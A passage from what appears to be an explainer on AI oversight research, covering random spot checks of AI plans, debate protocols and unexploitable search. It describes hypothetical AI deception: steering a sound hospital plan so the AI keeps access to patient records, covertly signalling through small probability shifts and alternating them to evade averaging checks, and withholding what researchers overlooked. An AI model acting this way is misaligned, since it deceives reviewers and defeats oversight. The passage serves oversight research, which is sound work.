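Questions prompted by the conversation may not meet the second condition, because the AI's answers can steer them. Zhang and colleagues therefore mix the two approaches. Before each round, the reviewer sets the probability of drawing a question at random, and otherwise she asks what she likes. The AI must not be able to distinguish the two kinds of question. If only a fifth of the organiser's questions are random, she needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332, because the guarantee counts only the random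 ones.

Splitting her checks still makes sense for a reviewer who doesn't know whether the AI is fallible or strategic. If she spends 25 of her 50 checks on the AI's stated doubts and 25 on random leaves, the random checks have a 2.5% chance of finding the flaw if there is only one, and a 40% chance of finding at least one if there are 20. Those chances stay the same even if the AI's list of doubts is useless.

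Some subjects allow much stronger checks. Suppose an AI has multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and says that the result is C. The reviewer picks a random list t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If any entry of C is wrong, at least half of the possible lists reveal the error, so five random lists all miss it at most 1 time in 32. The hospital's nearest equivalent might be a rehearsal that restores every backup and runs the new system for a day, since this could expose a flaw anywhere in the plan.

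Zhang and colleagues ran their trials without human participants, and they acknowledge that the reliability of human reviewers remains untested. They cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. People who review a plan by opening single leaves may run into the same problem.

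### Sound plans that serve another purpose

An AI can also steer a plan without including a false statement. Suppose the hospital plan involves ten decisions, such as which supplier to use, and each has four acceptable options. That makes 4¹⁰ sound plans, or about a million. The AI could pick the one that lets it access the patient records after the project ends. A reviewer who checked all 1,000 leaves would find them all true.

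*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) raises this problem for debates that end in the correct verdict. In its example, a debater who argues that a bridge is unsafe may be right and may use only accurate evidence, but choose evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe that the owner was neglectful, which nobody debated.

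Their theorems cover only the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice gives a probability for each step. The judge has to tolerate small errors, so Alice can shift every probability slightly up or down to signal a hidden yes or no. For the least sensitive computations (K = 1), shifts below 1/2,400 barely affect her chance of winning. The information she reveals grows with Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps. With shifts of 1/2,400, signalling one yes or no would take on the order of six million steps, so she couldn't signal this way in a debate about a plan with 1,000 leaves.

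Choosing among correct answers can reveal much more. In another of Holland and colleagues' examples, an AI has to return any correct entry from a list. A hidden fact determines which half of the list contains three-quarters of the correct entries. Anyone who sees one randomly chosen correct entry can guess the hidden fact with 75% accuracy.

Holland and colleagues partly address the small shifts by letting the opponent challenge Alice's average error over a run of recent steps. Catching a constant shift of 1/2,400 takes a run of at least 256 steps and more work from the judge. Alice could still try to evade the check by alternating the direction of her shifts so that they average out. Holland and colleagues measure only how much information the debate reveals, so their results don't show how much harm a steered plan could do.

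Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving consider the harm more directly in *Unexploitable search*. Their example is an AI that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound, but the AI consistently fails to mention what the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that ordinary training should discourage this, because if people can recognise an overlooked problem once they hear about it, they will prefer the answer that mentions it. The reply was that a convincing explanation may be hard to find, and that the harm may come from a pattern across many answers that no reviewer sees together.

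Pfau and Irving want to make the AI choose unpredictably among equally good answers. In their game, Bob secretly picks a test for harmful answers, and then Alice gives an answer. If the test flags her answer, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good answer that it doesn't flag. With unlimited computation, Alice's best strategy is to spread her choices evenly over all the good answers. If every harmful answer has a harmless counterpart of similar quality, at least half of her answers will be harmless.

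The same commenter thought half was far too low. He also worried that Bob could reverse his tests so that they flagged harmless answers, which would push a well-behaved Alice into giving harmful ones. He preferred to penalise an AI for departing from what a capable person would have written. The reply was that developers may not have enough people capable of advanced research.

The hospital's reviewer could ask the AI for four suppliers that all meet her requirements and pick one at random, though the AI would still decide which four to name.
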